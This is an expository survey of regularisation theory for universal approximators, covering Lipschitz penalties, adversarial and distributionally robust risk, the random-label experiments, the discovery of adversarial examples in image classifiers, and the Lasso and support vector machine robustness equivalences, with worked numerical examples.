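# Regularisation theory for universal approximators and adversarial robustness

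## Basic concepts: risk, regularisation and robustness

Regularisation means adding a penalty to the quantity that a training procedure minimises. The penalty grows with some measure of the model's complexity, usually the size of its coefficients or the steepness of its output, so the procedure gives up a little accuracy on the training data in exchange for a simpler or smoother model. Practitioners mostly use it to prevent overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and predicts badly on new ones. A model is adversarially robust if small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not spoil its answer. Regularisation and robustness are closely related. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of decision-making under uncertain probabilities, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out that many popular penalties can also be interpreted as protection against a worst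 case.

### Predictors, losses and penalties

A predictor $v$ takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a guess $v(x)$ at a label $y$. A loss measures the error, for instance as the squared error $(v(x)-y)^2$. With the predictor held fixed, the loss is a function of the data point alone, $f(x,y)=(v(x)-y)^2$. Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2021) write the loss this way in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, and their results concern the steepness of $f$ more than that of $v$.

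Data points come from a distribution $\mu$, and the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$ is the risk of the predictor. Since $\mu$ is unknown in practice, training minimises the average loss over a sample, called the empirical risk. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) describes overfitting as the case where the risk is much larger than the empirical risk. The empirical risk is also $\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$ if $\mu$ is the distribution that puts equal weight on each training example.

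The regularised risk adds a penalty $P(v)$ with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + \lambda\,P(v).$$

Suppose the sample is the single point $x=1$, $y=2$, the predictor is $v(x)=wx$, and the penalty is $w^2$. The procedure then minimises $(w-2)^2+\lambda w^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $w=2/(1+\lambda)$, so without a penalty the line has slope 2 and passes through the point, and with $\lambda=1$ the slope falls to 1. The procedure does not specify which penalty to use or how heavily to weigh it. Interpreting the penalised objective as a worst-case loss would determine both.

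### Universal approximators

Some classes of predictors cannot fit certain targets well, whatever data they are given. For example, every straight line differs from $x^2$ by at least one half somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1. Universal approximators do not have this limitation. Petersen and Zech define one as a set of functions that can approximate any continuous target to within any tolerance throughout any closed and bounded region.

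Neural networks are the best-known example. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, $\max(t,0)$. A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of many such neurons, and its width is the number of neurons. Petersen and Zech prove a version of the classical theorem that one-hidden-layer networks of unlimited width form a universal approximator exactly when the activation function, which may have a few jumps, is not a polynomial. With a cubic activation function, for example, the output is always a polynomial of degree at most three, whatever the width. With ReLU neurons and a single input, the network's graph is a broken line with one kink per neuron, and a broken line with enough kinks can closely follow any continuous curve.

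The other standard example comes from kernel methods, which build predictors from a similarity function called the kernel. The Gaussian kernel $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ is a smooth bump centred at $x'$ with width $\sigma$. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with certain limits of these sums, form a function space called the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). *Universal Kernels* (Micchelli, Xu and Zhang, 2006) gives conditions under which a kernel can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and the Gaussian kernel meets them.

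These theorems establish that a good approximation exists, but not how wide the network must be or whether training will find it. More importantly for robustness, they bound the error in the network's values but not in its slopes. For example, if the target is the constant 0 and the tolerance is 0.01, the function $0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$ meets the tolerance everywhere, yet its slope reaches 100. The steepness does little harm here, because the output never moves by more than 0.02, but a penalty on the steepest slope would be as large for this function as for a straight line of slope 100. The theorems also do not limit the network's values outside the region of approximation.

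### Norms, dual norms and Lipschitz constants

The steepness of a function with several inputs depends on how we measure the size of a change in the input. We can measure it with a norm, a rule that assigns a length to a vector. For the change $\delta=(0.3,-0.4)$, the Euclidean norm gives $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$, the sum norm adds the absolute entries to give 0.7, and the maximum norm takes the largest absolute entry, 0.4.

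Each norm has a dual norm. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which the dual norm of a vector $w$ is the largest value of $w\cdot\delta = w_1\delta_1+w_2\delta_2+\dots$ over all changes $\delta$ of length 1. This is the steepest rise of the linear function $w\cdot x$ per unit of input change. For $v(x)=3x_1+4x_2$, this steepest rise depends on the norm as follows.

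| Norm on the input change | Best change of length 1 | Dual norm of (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 |
| Maximum | (1, 1) | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Sum | (0, 1) | 4 |

The maximum norm and the sum norm are each other's duals, and the Euclidean norm is its own. The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimensions. If a linear function gives weight 1 to each of 10,000 pixels, its steepest rise is 100 in the Euclidean norm and 10,000 in the maximum norm. The second figure is larger because the maximum norm lets an adversary change every pixel slightly, and the small effects add up. The maximum norm is the typical choice for images, according to *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025).

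The Lipschitz constant extends steepness to functions that bend. It is the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input, over all pairs of points:

$$\mathrm{lip}(f)=\sup_{z\neq z'}\frac{|f(z)-f(z')|}{\|z-z'\|},$$

where "sup" stands for the smallest number that no value exceeds, in effect the maximum. For a linear function the Lipschitz constant is simply the dual norm of the weights, so $3x_1+4x_2$ has Lipschitz constant 5 in the Euclidean norm. The loss can behave quite differently from the predictor. With the label fixed, the absolute error $|v(x)-y|$ inherits the constant 5. The squared error has no finite constant at all over the whole plane, since it becomes steeper without limit as the prediction moves away from the label. And because the definition takes the worst pair of points anywhere, one steep spot far from all the data sets the value for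 the entire function.

Universal approximation is compatible with a bounded Lipschitz constant when the target functions satisfy the same bound. Eckstein (2020) showed in *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* that, for any fixed $L$, one-layer networks with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant at most $L$ as closely as desired on bounded sets. This result needed its own proof, which draws on earlier results about approximating a function together with its derivatives.

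### Moving each input: adversarial risk

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Petersen and Zech make this precise by comparing the classifier with a "ground truth", which represents how a human would label the input. A point $x'$ is an adversarial example to $x$ if it lies within a given distance of $x$, the ground truth assigns both points the same meaningful class, and the classifier labels $x$ correctly but $x'$ incorrectly.

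Suppose a classifier outputs +1 where $3x_1+4x_2$ is positive and −1 elsewhere. It correctly classifies the input $(0.2, 0.1)$, whose true label is +1, with a score of 1.0. An adversary who can change each coordinate by up to 0.15 can subtract 0.15 from both to reach $(0.05,-0.05)$, where the score is −0.05 and the output flips to −1. An adversary who can move the input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.15 can lower the score by at most $5\times0.15=0.75$, so the score stays at or above 0.25 and the output remains +1.

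The adversarial risk averages this worst case over the data. With $r$ for the size of the allowed change, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le r} f(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The supremum is inside the average, so the opponent picks a separate $\delta$ for every data point after seeing the point and the predictor. If we add a second training point, $(0.5,0.5)$ with label +1 and score 3.5, and set the loss to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical risk is 0. At $r=0.15$ the adversarial risk is one half in the maximum norm and 0 in the Euclidean norm.

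Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, warn that adversarial risk has no universally agreed definition. The formula above, unlike the verbal definition of an adversarial example, keeps the old label $y$ even if the altered input belongs to another class. As Pydi and Jog note, even a perfect classifier can then have a positive adversarial risk, and in a two-class problem the risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least $2r$ apart.

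### Moving the distribution: transport cost and distributionally robust risk

An adversary might alter the distribution that inputs come from instead of altering inputs one at a time. Optimal transport provides a distance between distributions that can measure such a change. Kuhn and colleagues describe the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan is a way to reshape one pile into the other by moving sand. Each move has a cost per unit of sand, and the transport cost between the distributions is the lowest total cost of any plan.

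Let $\mu$ put half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let $\nu$ put a quarter at 0 and three quarters at 1. The cost of moving mass is the amount moved times the distance. One plan moves all the mass at 0 to 1 and a quarter of the total mass back, for a cost of $0.5+0.25=0.75$. Another moves only a quarter of the total mass from 0 to 1, for a cost of 0.25. At least that much mass must move from 0 to 1 under any plan, so the transport cost between $\mu$ and $\nu$ is 0.25.

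The transport ball of radius $r$ around $\mu$ contains every distribution whose transport cost from $\mu$ is at most $r$. When the cost is a distance, as here, it is also known as a Wasserstein ball. The distributionally robust risk is the largest expected loss over the ball:

$$\sup_{\nu\,:\,\mathrm{cost}(\mu,\nu)\le r}\mathbb{E}_\nu[f].$$

Minimising a worst case over a set of distributions predates its use in machine learning. Kuhn and colleagues trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. In machine learning, it is used because the sample is at best an imprecise picture of the true distribution. To compare it with the adversarial risk, one usually sets the transport cost of changing a label to infinity, so that only inputs move.

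*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) compares the two kinds of opponent. One may move each input within a small ball, and the other may shift the whole distribution. The first opponent's limit applies to each point separately, so allowance left unused at one point cannot be transferred to another. The second opponent's limit applies to the average distance moved. With a limit of $r=0.1$, this opponent may move every point by 0.1, or move 1 per cent of the mass by 10 and leave the rest in place.

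Suppose all the data sit at 0 and the predictor is correct below 0.5 and wrong from 0.5 onwards. At $r=0.1$ the adversarial risk is 0, since no point can move as far as 0.5. The distributionally robust risk is 0.2, because the opponent can move a fifth of the mass to 0.5, where the predictor is wrong. This uses the whole budget, since $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

If every point moves by at most $r$, the average move is also at most $r$, so the adversarial risk never exceeds the distributionally robust risk at the same radius. The ∞-Wasserstein ball limits the longest move rather than the average, however little mass makes that move. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the robust risk over this ball equals the adversarial risk when the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values.

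### From a worst case to a penalty

The Lipschitz constant ties the second opponent to regularisation. Moving a unit of mass a distance $d$ raises its loss by at most $\mathrm{lip}(f)\cdot d$. The average distance is at most $r$, so the average loss rises by at most $r\,\mathrm{lip}(f)$:

$$\sup_{\nu\,:\,\mathrm{cost}(\mu,\nu)\le r}\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+r\,\mathrm{lip}(f).$$

The right-hand side is a regularised risk whose penalty is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and whose weight is the radius of the ball, so neither is arbitrary. A predictor that makes the right-hand side small has small risk under every distribution in the ball, and hence against every adversary that moves each input by at most $r$.

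The upper bound can be much larger than the true worst case, however. In the example with the threshold at 0.5, the loss jumps, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite and the bound is useless, although the true worst case is only 0.2. A milder case is the loss $f(x)=\min(|x|,1)$, which has Lipschitz constant 1, again with all the data at 0. At $r=0.5$ the opponent moves everything by 0.5, and both sides of the inequality equal 0.5. At $r=2$ the bound is 2, but the worst case cannot be above 1 because the loss never exceeds 1. Minimising the right-hand side at that radius guards against a loss that no distribution can produce, and may reduce accuracy. This raises the question of which losses, data distributions and radii make the bound exact.

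## Classical regularisation and its limits for very expressive models

### Tikhonov's method for ill-posed problems

Regularisation began as a way to solve equations whose solutions are unstable. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov published the method in two short notes in 1963, *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* and *On the regularization of ill-posed problems*. According to the biography *Andrey Nikolayevich Tikhonov*, the idea grew out of his research on exploration for natural resources, which involves inferring what lies underground from surface measurements.

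A problem is ill-posed if it has no solution or many, or if a slight change in the data changes the solution drastically. For example, the equations $w_1+w_2=2$ and $w_1+1.001\,w_2=2.001$ have the solution $(1,1)$, but if a measurement error turns 2.001 into 2.002, the solution becomes $(0,2)$. Tikhonov regularisation instead chooses the $w$ that minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the answer is $(1.00, 1.00)$ to two decimals for both versions of the data. This answer is stable, but it no longer satisfies the equations exactly. The method is called ridge regression in statistics, and weight decay when applied to the weights of a neural network.

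Learning from examples is ill-posed too, since infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points. Poggio and Girosi (1990), in *Regularization Algorithms for Learning That Are Equivalent to Multilayer Networks*, connected Tikhonov's approach to neural networks, and Girosi, Jones and Poggio (1995), in *Regularization Theory and Neural Networks Architectures*, widened the connection. They assume that similar inputs should have similar outputs, and look for the predictor that minimises

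$$\sum_{i}(v(x_i)-y_i)^2+\lambda\,\Phi[v],$$

where $\Phi$ measures how much $v$ oscillates. To compute $\Phi$, one splits $v$ into waves of different frequencies and gives the high frequencies a larger weight. If the weights come from a Gaussian of width 1, a wave of frequency 5 adds about 160,000 times as much to the penalty as a wave of frequency 1 with the same energy. For a wide range of such penalties, the best predictor is a weighted sum of identical bumps, one centred on each data point, plus a polynomial in some cases. This is a network with one hidden layer, and Girosi and colleagues note that such networks can approximate functions in much the same way as ordinary neural networks.

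### The RKHS norm and the representer theorem

The norm of an RKHS is a penalty of this kind. For a weighted sum of bumps, $v=\sum_i c_i\,k(\cdot,z_i)$, it is

$$\|v\|^2=\sum_i\sum_j c_i c_j\,k(z_i,z_j).$$

With the Gaussian kernel, a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. If we add a bump of height −1 in almost the same place, the two nearly cancel and the norm falls almost to 0. The norm comes from an inner product between functions that has the reproducing property, which means that the inner product of $v$ with the bump centred at $x$ equals $v(x)$.

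Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, use the reproducing property to reduce an infinite-dimensional search to a finite one. For any loss on the training points plus any strictly increasing function of $\|v\|$, every minimiser is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training inputs. They credit Kimeldorf and Wahba (1971) with the case of squared error and squared norm. The proof splits a candidate $v$ into a sum of such bumps and a remainder $u$ perpendicular to all of them. By the reproducing property, $u$ is zero at every training point, so deleting a nonzero $u$ leaves the loss unchanged and makes the norm smaller. A minimiser must therefore have $u = 0$.

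Kernel ridge regression minimises squared error with the penalty $\lambda\|v\|^2$. Its coefficients solve the linear system $(K+\lambda I)c=y$, where $K$ is the table of kernel values between training inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. For example, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 and two data points, $x=0$ with label 1 and $x=1$ with label −1, the kernel value between the points is $e^{-1/2}\approx0.607$. By symmetry the coefficients are $a$ and $-a$, and the system reduces to $a(1+\lambda-0.607)=1$.

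| λ | Coefficients | Predictions at the two points | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.54 | ±1.00 | 5.08 |
| 0.1 | ±2.03 | ±0.80 | 3.23 |
| 0.5 | ±1.12 | ±0.44 | 0.99 |

At $\lambda=0$ the predictor is the smallest-norm function in the space that passes through both points. A larger $\lambda$ flattens the curve.

### Why a norm ball limits capacity

The RKHS of the Gaussian kernel is a universal approximator, so for any finite set of distinct points and any labels, it contains a function that fits them exactly. Some fits need a much larger norm than others. In the example, the smallest norm that fits the data exactly is 2.3 with opposite labels, but would be 1.1 if both labels were 1. With opposite labels and the points only 0.1 apart, it rises to 20. A norm ball of radius $B$ consists of all functions with norm at most $B$, so the ball of radius 10 contains no function that goes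 from 1 to −1 over a distance of 0.1. The norm also bounds the slope by $\|v\|/\sigma$ for a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, although the actual slope is often far smaller.

Rademacher complexity quantifies the limit. If each of $n$ inputs gets a random label $s_i=\pm1$, the Rademacher complexity of a class is the expected value of the largest average of $s_i v(x_i)$ over functions $v$ in the class. For predictors with outputs between −1 and 1, a value of 1 means that the class can fit pure noise. In a norm ball of radius $B$, the reproducing property makes the average equal to the inner product of $v$ with $\frac1n\sum_i s_i k(\cdot,x_i)$. The random signs mostly cancel, so this sum has an expected norm of at most $1/\sqrt n$, and the complexity of the ball is at most $B/\sqrt n$. With $B=10$ and 10,000 examples, it is at most 0.1.

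Each ball is therefore limited, but the union of all the balls is the whole universal space. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the general method, structural risk minimisation. This method arranges the predictors in a sequence of classes of growing capacity, and picks the predictor with the smallest sum of training error and a term that grows with the capacity of its class. The capacity of a class does not depend on its number of parameters. The paper gives the example of the family $\sin(\alpha x)$, which has one parameter but infinite capacity by the standard measure for classifiers, because for any $n$ the family can label some set of $n$ points in every possible way.

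### Penalties on weights and penalties on functions

The RKHS norm depends only on the function, however one writes it as a sum of bumps. Weight decay, the usual penalty for neural networks, can take different values for the same function. The ReLU satisfies $\max(10t,0)=10\max(t,0)$, so we can multiply all the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing the network's output on any input. If the squared weights of each of these two layers sum to 50, weight decay rises from 100 to 5,000.5, while the Lipschitz constant and the adversarial risk stay the same. If the neurons in the first of these layers also add constants, we have to multiply those by 10 too, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) explains.

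If training finds the weights with the smallest penalty for each function, weight decay penalises steepness in a single neuron. With incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$, the smallest value of $a^2+b^2$ for a given slope is $2|ab|$, which is twice the slope's magnitude. But the size of the penalty depends on the architecture. A network with one neuron and two weights can compute $1024\max(x,0)$ with a penalty of 2,048, when both weights equal 32. A chain of ten weights, each equal to 2, computes the same function with a penalty of 40. In this example, the same setting of $\lambda$ therefore restrains the deep network much less than the shallow one.

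Gradient descent may also fail to reach the version with the smallest penalty, because its steps depend on how the weights are scaled. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 neurons from two starting points that computed the same function. They made the second from the first by multiplying the incoming weights of randomly chosen neurons by a large factor and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from a few examples at a time, did considerably worse from the rescaled start, and in many cases its error was too large to fit on their plots.

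As an alternative, Neyshabur and colleagues multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output and penalise the norm of these products. The factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel within each product, so rescaling has no effect. This path penalty is closer to a penalty on the function, but it still depends on which weights represent the function. For example, two neurons that both compute $\max(x,0)$, with outgoing weights 5 and −5, add up to the zero function, yet the path penalty is positive. In an RKHS, the sum of two bumps that cancel in this way has norm 0. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) proposes a way to rescale ReLU networks, because gradient-based training depends on the scaling.

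### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether weight decay limits capacity well enough in practice. They used CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random class, which left no relation between images and labels to learn, and trained standard networks with the same settings they used for the true labels. They also trained the networks on the true labels with and without weight decay and random cropping of the images.

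| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, regularisers on | Test accuracy, regularisers off | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 53.4% (weight decay only) | 52.4% | 100% |

The networks trained on random labels scored about 10 per cent on new images, the same as guessing. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the network learned 95 per cent of the random labels. With weight decay and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), it still learned 91 per cent.

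This result undermines any guarantee that depends only on the architecture and the training method, because such a guarantee would also have to hold for the random labels, where training accuracy is 100 per cent and test accuracy is 10 per cent. The Rademacher complexity of these networks is close to 1, so the classical bound is useless. The evidence against explicit penalties is weaker. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalisation, but they tested the regularisers normally used with these networks, not much stronger ones. They also report an exception, the small AlexNet, which failed to fit the random labels when trained with weight decay.

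"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ distinct examples with $d$ inputs each. The construction uses $d$ weights to turn each example into a single number, and gives each example its own neuron, with a threshold just below that example's number. Each neuron then outputs zero for all examples with smaller numbers, so the outgoing weights can be set one at a time, starting with the neuron for the smallest number. For the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, cropped to 2,352 values each as in the paper's experiments, this comes to 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of what the tested networks have. The resulting function can be very steep, and a smooth fit may need a far larger network.

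Kernel methods behave in a similar way. With no penalty, a kernel predictor that fitted every training label misclassified 1.2 per cent of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and adding a penalty did not help. This is the case $\lambda=0$ from the worked example, which selects the predictor with the smallest norm from all those that fit the data. However, the norm alone cannot predict which kernel will do better. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose from about 220 to 390 while the error halved. This does not contradict the theory of a single norm ball, because the two norms belong to different function spaces.

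Later work explains part of the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, and turns to bounds that depend on the trained predictor. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and argues that generalisation never needed rethinking. He relies on a classical bound that assigns each possible predictor a weight $P$ before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on new data is at most

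$$\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the trained network compresses to $C$ bits, $P$ can be roughly $2^{-C}$. With $n=50{,}000$, a network that compresses to 1,400 bits has an added term of about 0.1. Random labels cannot be compressed, and 50,000 of them in ten classes take about 166,000 bits, which makes the added term larger than 1. So the bound separates the two cases, which the Rademacher complexity cannot do. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that uses this method to guarantee an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR10 for a network with millions of weights. He also shows that other models can behave this way. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient, follows simple data smoothly and can still fit pure noise.

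Sterkenburg and colleagues are not convinced that this settles the matter. Such bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data also compress well, which depends on the data having a suitable structure. In their view, classical theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a class to good generalisation, but there is no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual predictor. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. The bounds can certify a particular network after training, but why training on natural images produces compressible networks remains an open question. All of these bounds concern the average error on new data from the same distribution.

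### Accurate predictors with steep slopes

A low average error does not restrict a predictor's slopes either. Adding the steep wave from the discussion of universal approximators, $0.01\sin(10{,}000x)$, to a predictor hardly changes its training and test errors, although the frequency-based penalty of Girosi and colleagues would be enormous for this wave.

With the absolute error as the loss, the wave changes the adversarial risk and the distributionally robust risk by at most 0.01, whatever the radius $r$. It can raise the Lipschitz-regularised risk far more, by about $100r$ if we start from a constant predictor, which is 5 at $r=0.05$.

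A predictor that sums 10,000 inputs and multiplies the result by 0.01 has the same Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm as the wave, 100. An adversary who adds 0.05 to every input moves this predictor's output by 5, whereas the wave reverses direction after a distance of about 0.0003.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that networks that classify images well can misclassify nearly identical copies of those images. For each image, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output it, while keeping all pixel values within the valid range. An exact search is too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered image that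 looked almost the same as the original but that the network misclassified. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs as ostriches.

In the MNIST experiments, low test error did not imply robustness to small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, which misclassified none of the training images and 1.64 per cent of the test images. They measured distortion as the root of the average squared change per pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Chosen changes with an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to 0. On the same images, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on only 5 per cent.

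Simple geometry accounts for much of this gap. If a score is a linear function of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, random noise raises it at some pixels and lowers it at others, and most of the effect cancels. A change of the same Euclidean length that raises the score at every pixel moves it $\sqrt{784}=28$ times as far as typical noise does. A guarantee about average error covers inputs that the data distribution produces, and this distribution almost never produces such a coordinated change. Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial images are extremely rare but lie close to virtually every test image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number.

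Overfitting, the obvious classical explanation for adversarial examples, does not fit the evidence well. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the training images. When they enlarged the changes designed for the first network to a distortion of 0.1, the altered images fooled the second network 43 per cent of the time, compared with 2.7 per cent for random noise of the same size. At the original, smaller distortion they fooled it only 5.9 per cent of the time, so the examples carry over imperfectly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the main cause is that networks behave too much like linear functions, which fits the 10,000-input predictor above better than it fits the wave. The problem persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt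 to explain it.

Weight decay helped somewhat, at a high cost in accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers with different penalty weights.

| Weight-decay setting | Test error | Average distortion that brings accuracy to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.14 |

Szegedy and colleagues proposed measuring the instability of deep networks directly. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants, and each layer's constant can be bounded from its weights. For the eight layers of AlexNet that have weights, these bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000, even without the normalisation layers. They stress that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, as the wave illustrates. A sufficiently small bound does rule them out. They suggested penalising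 each layer's bound during training. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the product of the bounds unchanged, so a penalty on the product would avoid the main defect of weight decay, but a penalty on the sum would not.

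## Why robustness equals a norm penalty in linear models

For linear predictors, the Lipschitz bound on the distributionally robust risk often holds with equality, so minimising a penalised training error is the same as minimising the worst-case risk. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, credit El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) with the first such result, for Tikhonov regularisation. Two results from 2008 extended the equivalence to the Lasso and support vector machines.

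### The Lasso as protection against noisy features

The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. It tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Let $A$ be a table with one row per training example and one column per feature, $y$ the list of labels and $w$ the weights, so that the list of errors, or residuals, is $y-Aw$. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, suppose that each feature contains measurement error. An adversary may add to column $i$ any vector $\delta_i$ of Euclidean length at most $c_i$, whatever happens in the other columns. For every $w$, the worst case is

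$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le c_i}\Big\|y-Aw-\sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big\|_2=\|y-Aw\|_2+\sum_i c_i|w_i|.$$

The left side cannot exceed the right, because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The adversary reaches this bound by making every change parallel to the residual vector. Let $u$ be the unit vector in the direction of $y-Aw$, and let $\delta_i=-c_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,u$, where $\mathrm{sgn}$ is the sign. The change to column $i$ then lengthens the residual vector by exactly $c_i|w_i|$.

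For example, take two training examples with residuals 3 and 4, weights $w=(2,-1)$ and $c_1=c_2=0.5$. The residual vector has length 5, and the penalty is $0.5\times3=1.5$. The adversary subtracts $(0.3,0.4)$ from the first column and adds it to the second. The residuals become 3.9 and 5.2, so the residual vector now has length $6.5=5+1.5$.

With equal $c_i$, the right-hand side is the objective of the square-root Lasso, which uses the length of the residual vector instead of its square. Xu and colleagues note that this problem has the same solutions as the ordinary Lasso up to a change in the penalty weight. They also cover adversaries with a joint limit on all the columns, where some norm of the column lengths $\|\delta_1\|,\|\delta_2\|,\dots$ may not exceed $c$. The penalty is then $c$ times the dual norm of $w$. With the Euclidean norm, this is the result of El Ghaoui and Lebret.

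The equality also helps to explain why the Lasso drops features. Roughly, a feature gets a nonzero weight only if it remains relevant under every change the adversary could make. But protection against noise in the features does not guarantee stability, which means that deleting one training example changes the result only slightly. The same paper proves that an algorithm that encourages sparse solutions cannot be stable.

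This adversary differs from the one in the adversarial risk because its limit applies to each feature across the whole training set, not to each training example. In the numerical example, it changes both features of the first training example by 0.3 and both features of the second by 0.4, in proportion to the residuals.

### Support vector machines with a shared budget

A support vector machine classifies an input by the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. Its margin on an example with label $y$ is $y(w\cdot x+b)$, which is positive when the classification is correct. Training minimises the hinge loss, $\max(1-\text{margin},0)$, plus a penalty on $w$. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) let an adversary move the training inputs by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, with total distance $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$. If no linear classifier gets every training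 example right, the worst-case total hinge loss is the ordinary total plus $c\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm.

Moving an input by $\delta_i$ lowers its margin by at most $\|w\|_*\|\delta_i\|$, so an adversary with total budget $c$ can raise the total loss by at most $c\|w\|_*$. Since the data are not separable, every classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example has a negative margin, where the hinge loss rises by 1 for every unit of lost margin, so the adversary can reach the bound by using the entire budget on it. If every example had a margin well above 1, a small budget would not raise the loss, and the equality would fail.

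Earlier work on robust classification let every example move by up to $c$ at the same time. With 1,000 examples, the total movement can reach $1{,}000c$, and the penalty can be up to 1,000 times as heavy. Xu and colleagues think this is why ordinary regularised classifiers often do better than these robust ones when the noise is not adversarial.

They also use the equality to show that the machine generalises, without using a bound on the capacity of the class. They treat test examples as disturbed copies of training examples and, where possible, pair each test point with a nearby training point that has the same label. As the samples grow, the fraction of unpaired points tends to zero, and the penalty accounts for the small distances within pairs. The proof divides the input space into small cells, whose number grows exponentially with the input dimension, so the guarantee would need unrealistically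 large samples for images.

### Transport duality

Both proofs treat the training data as a finite list of points. To cover every distribution in a transport ball, one needs a way to calculate the worst case over infinitely many distributions. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved a theorem that reduces this to a search over a single number. Gao and Kleywegt released a similar theorem independently a few days later. Let $z=(x,y)$ be a data point and $c(z,z')$ the cost of moving a unit of mass from $z$ to $z'$. Then

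$$\sup_{\nu:\,\mathrm{cost}(\mu,\nu)\le r}\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big(f(z')-\lambda\,c(z,z')\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

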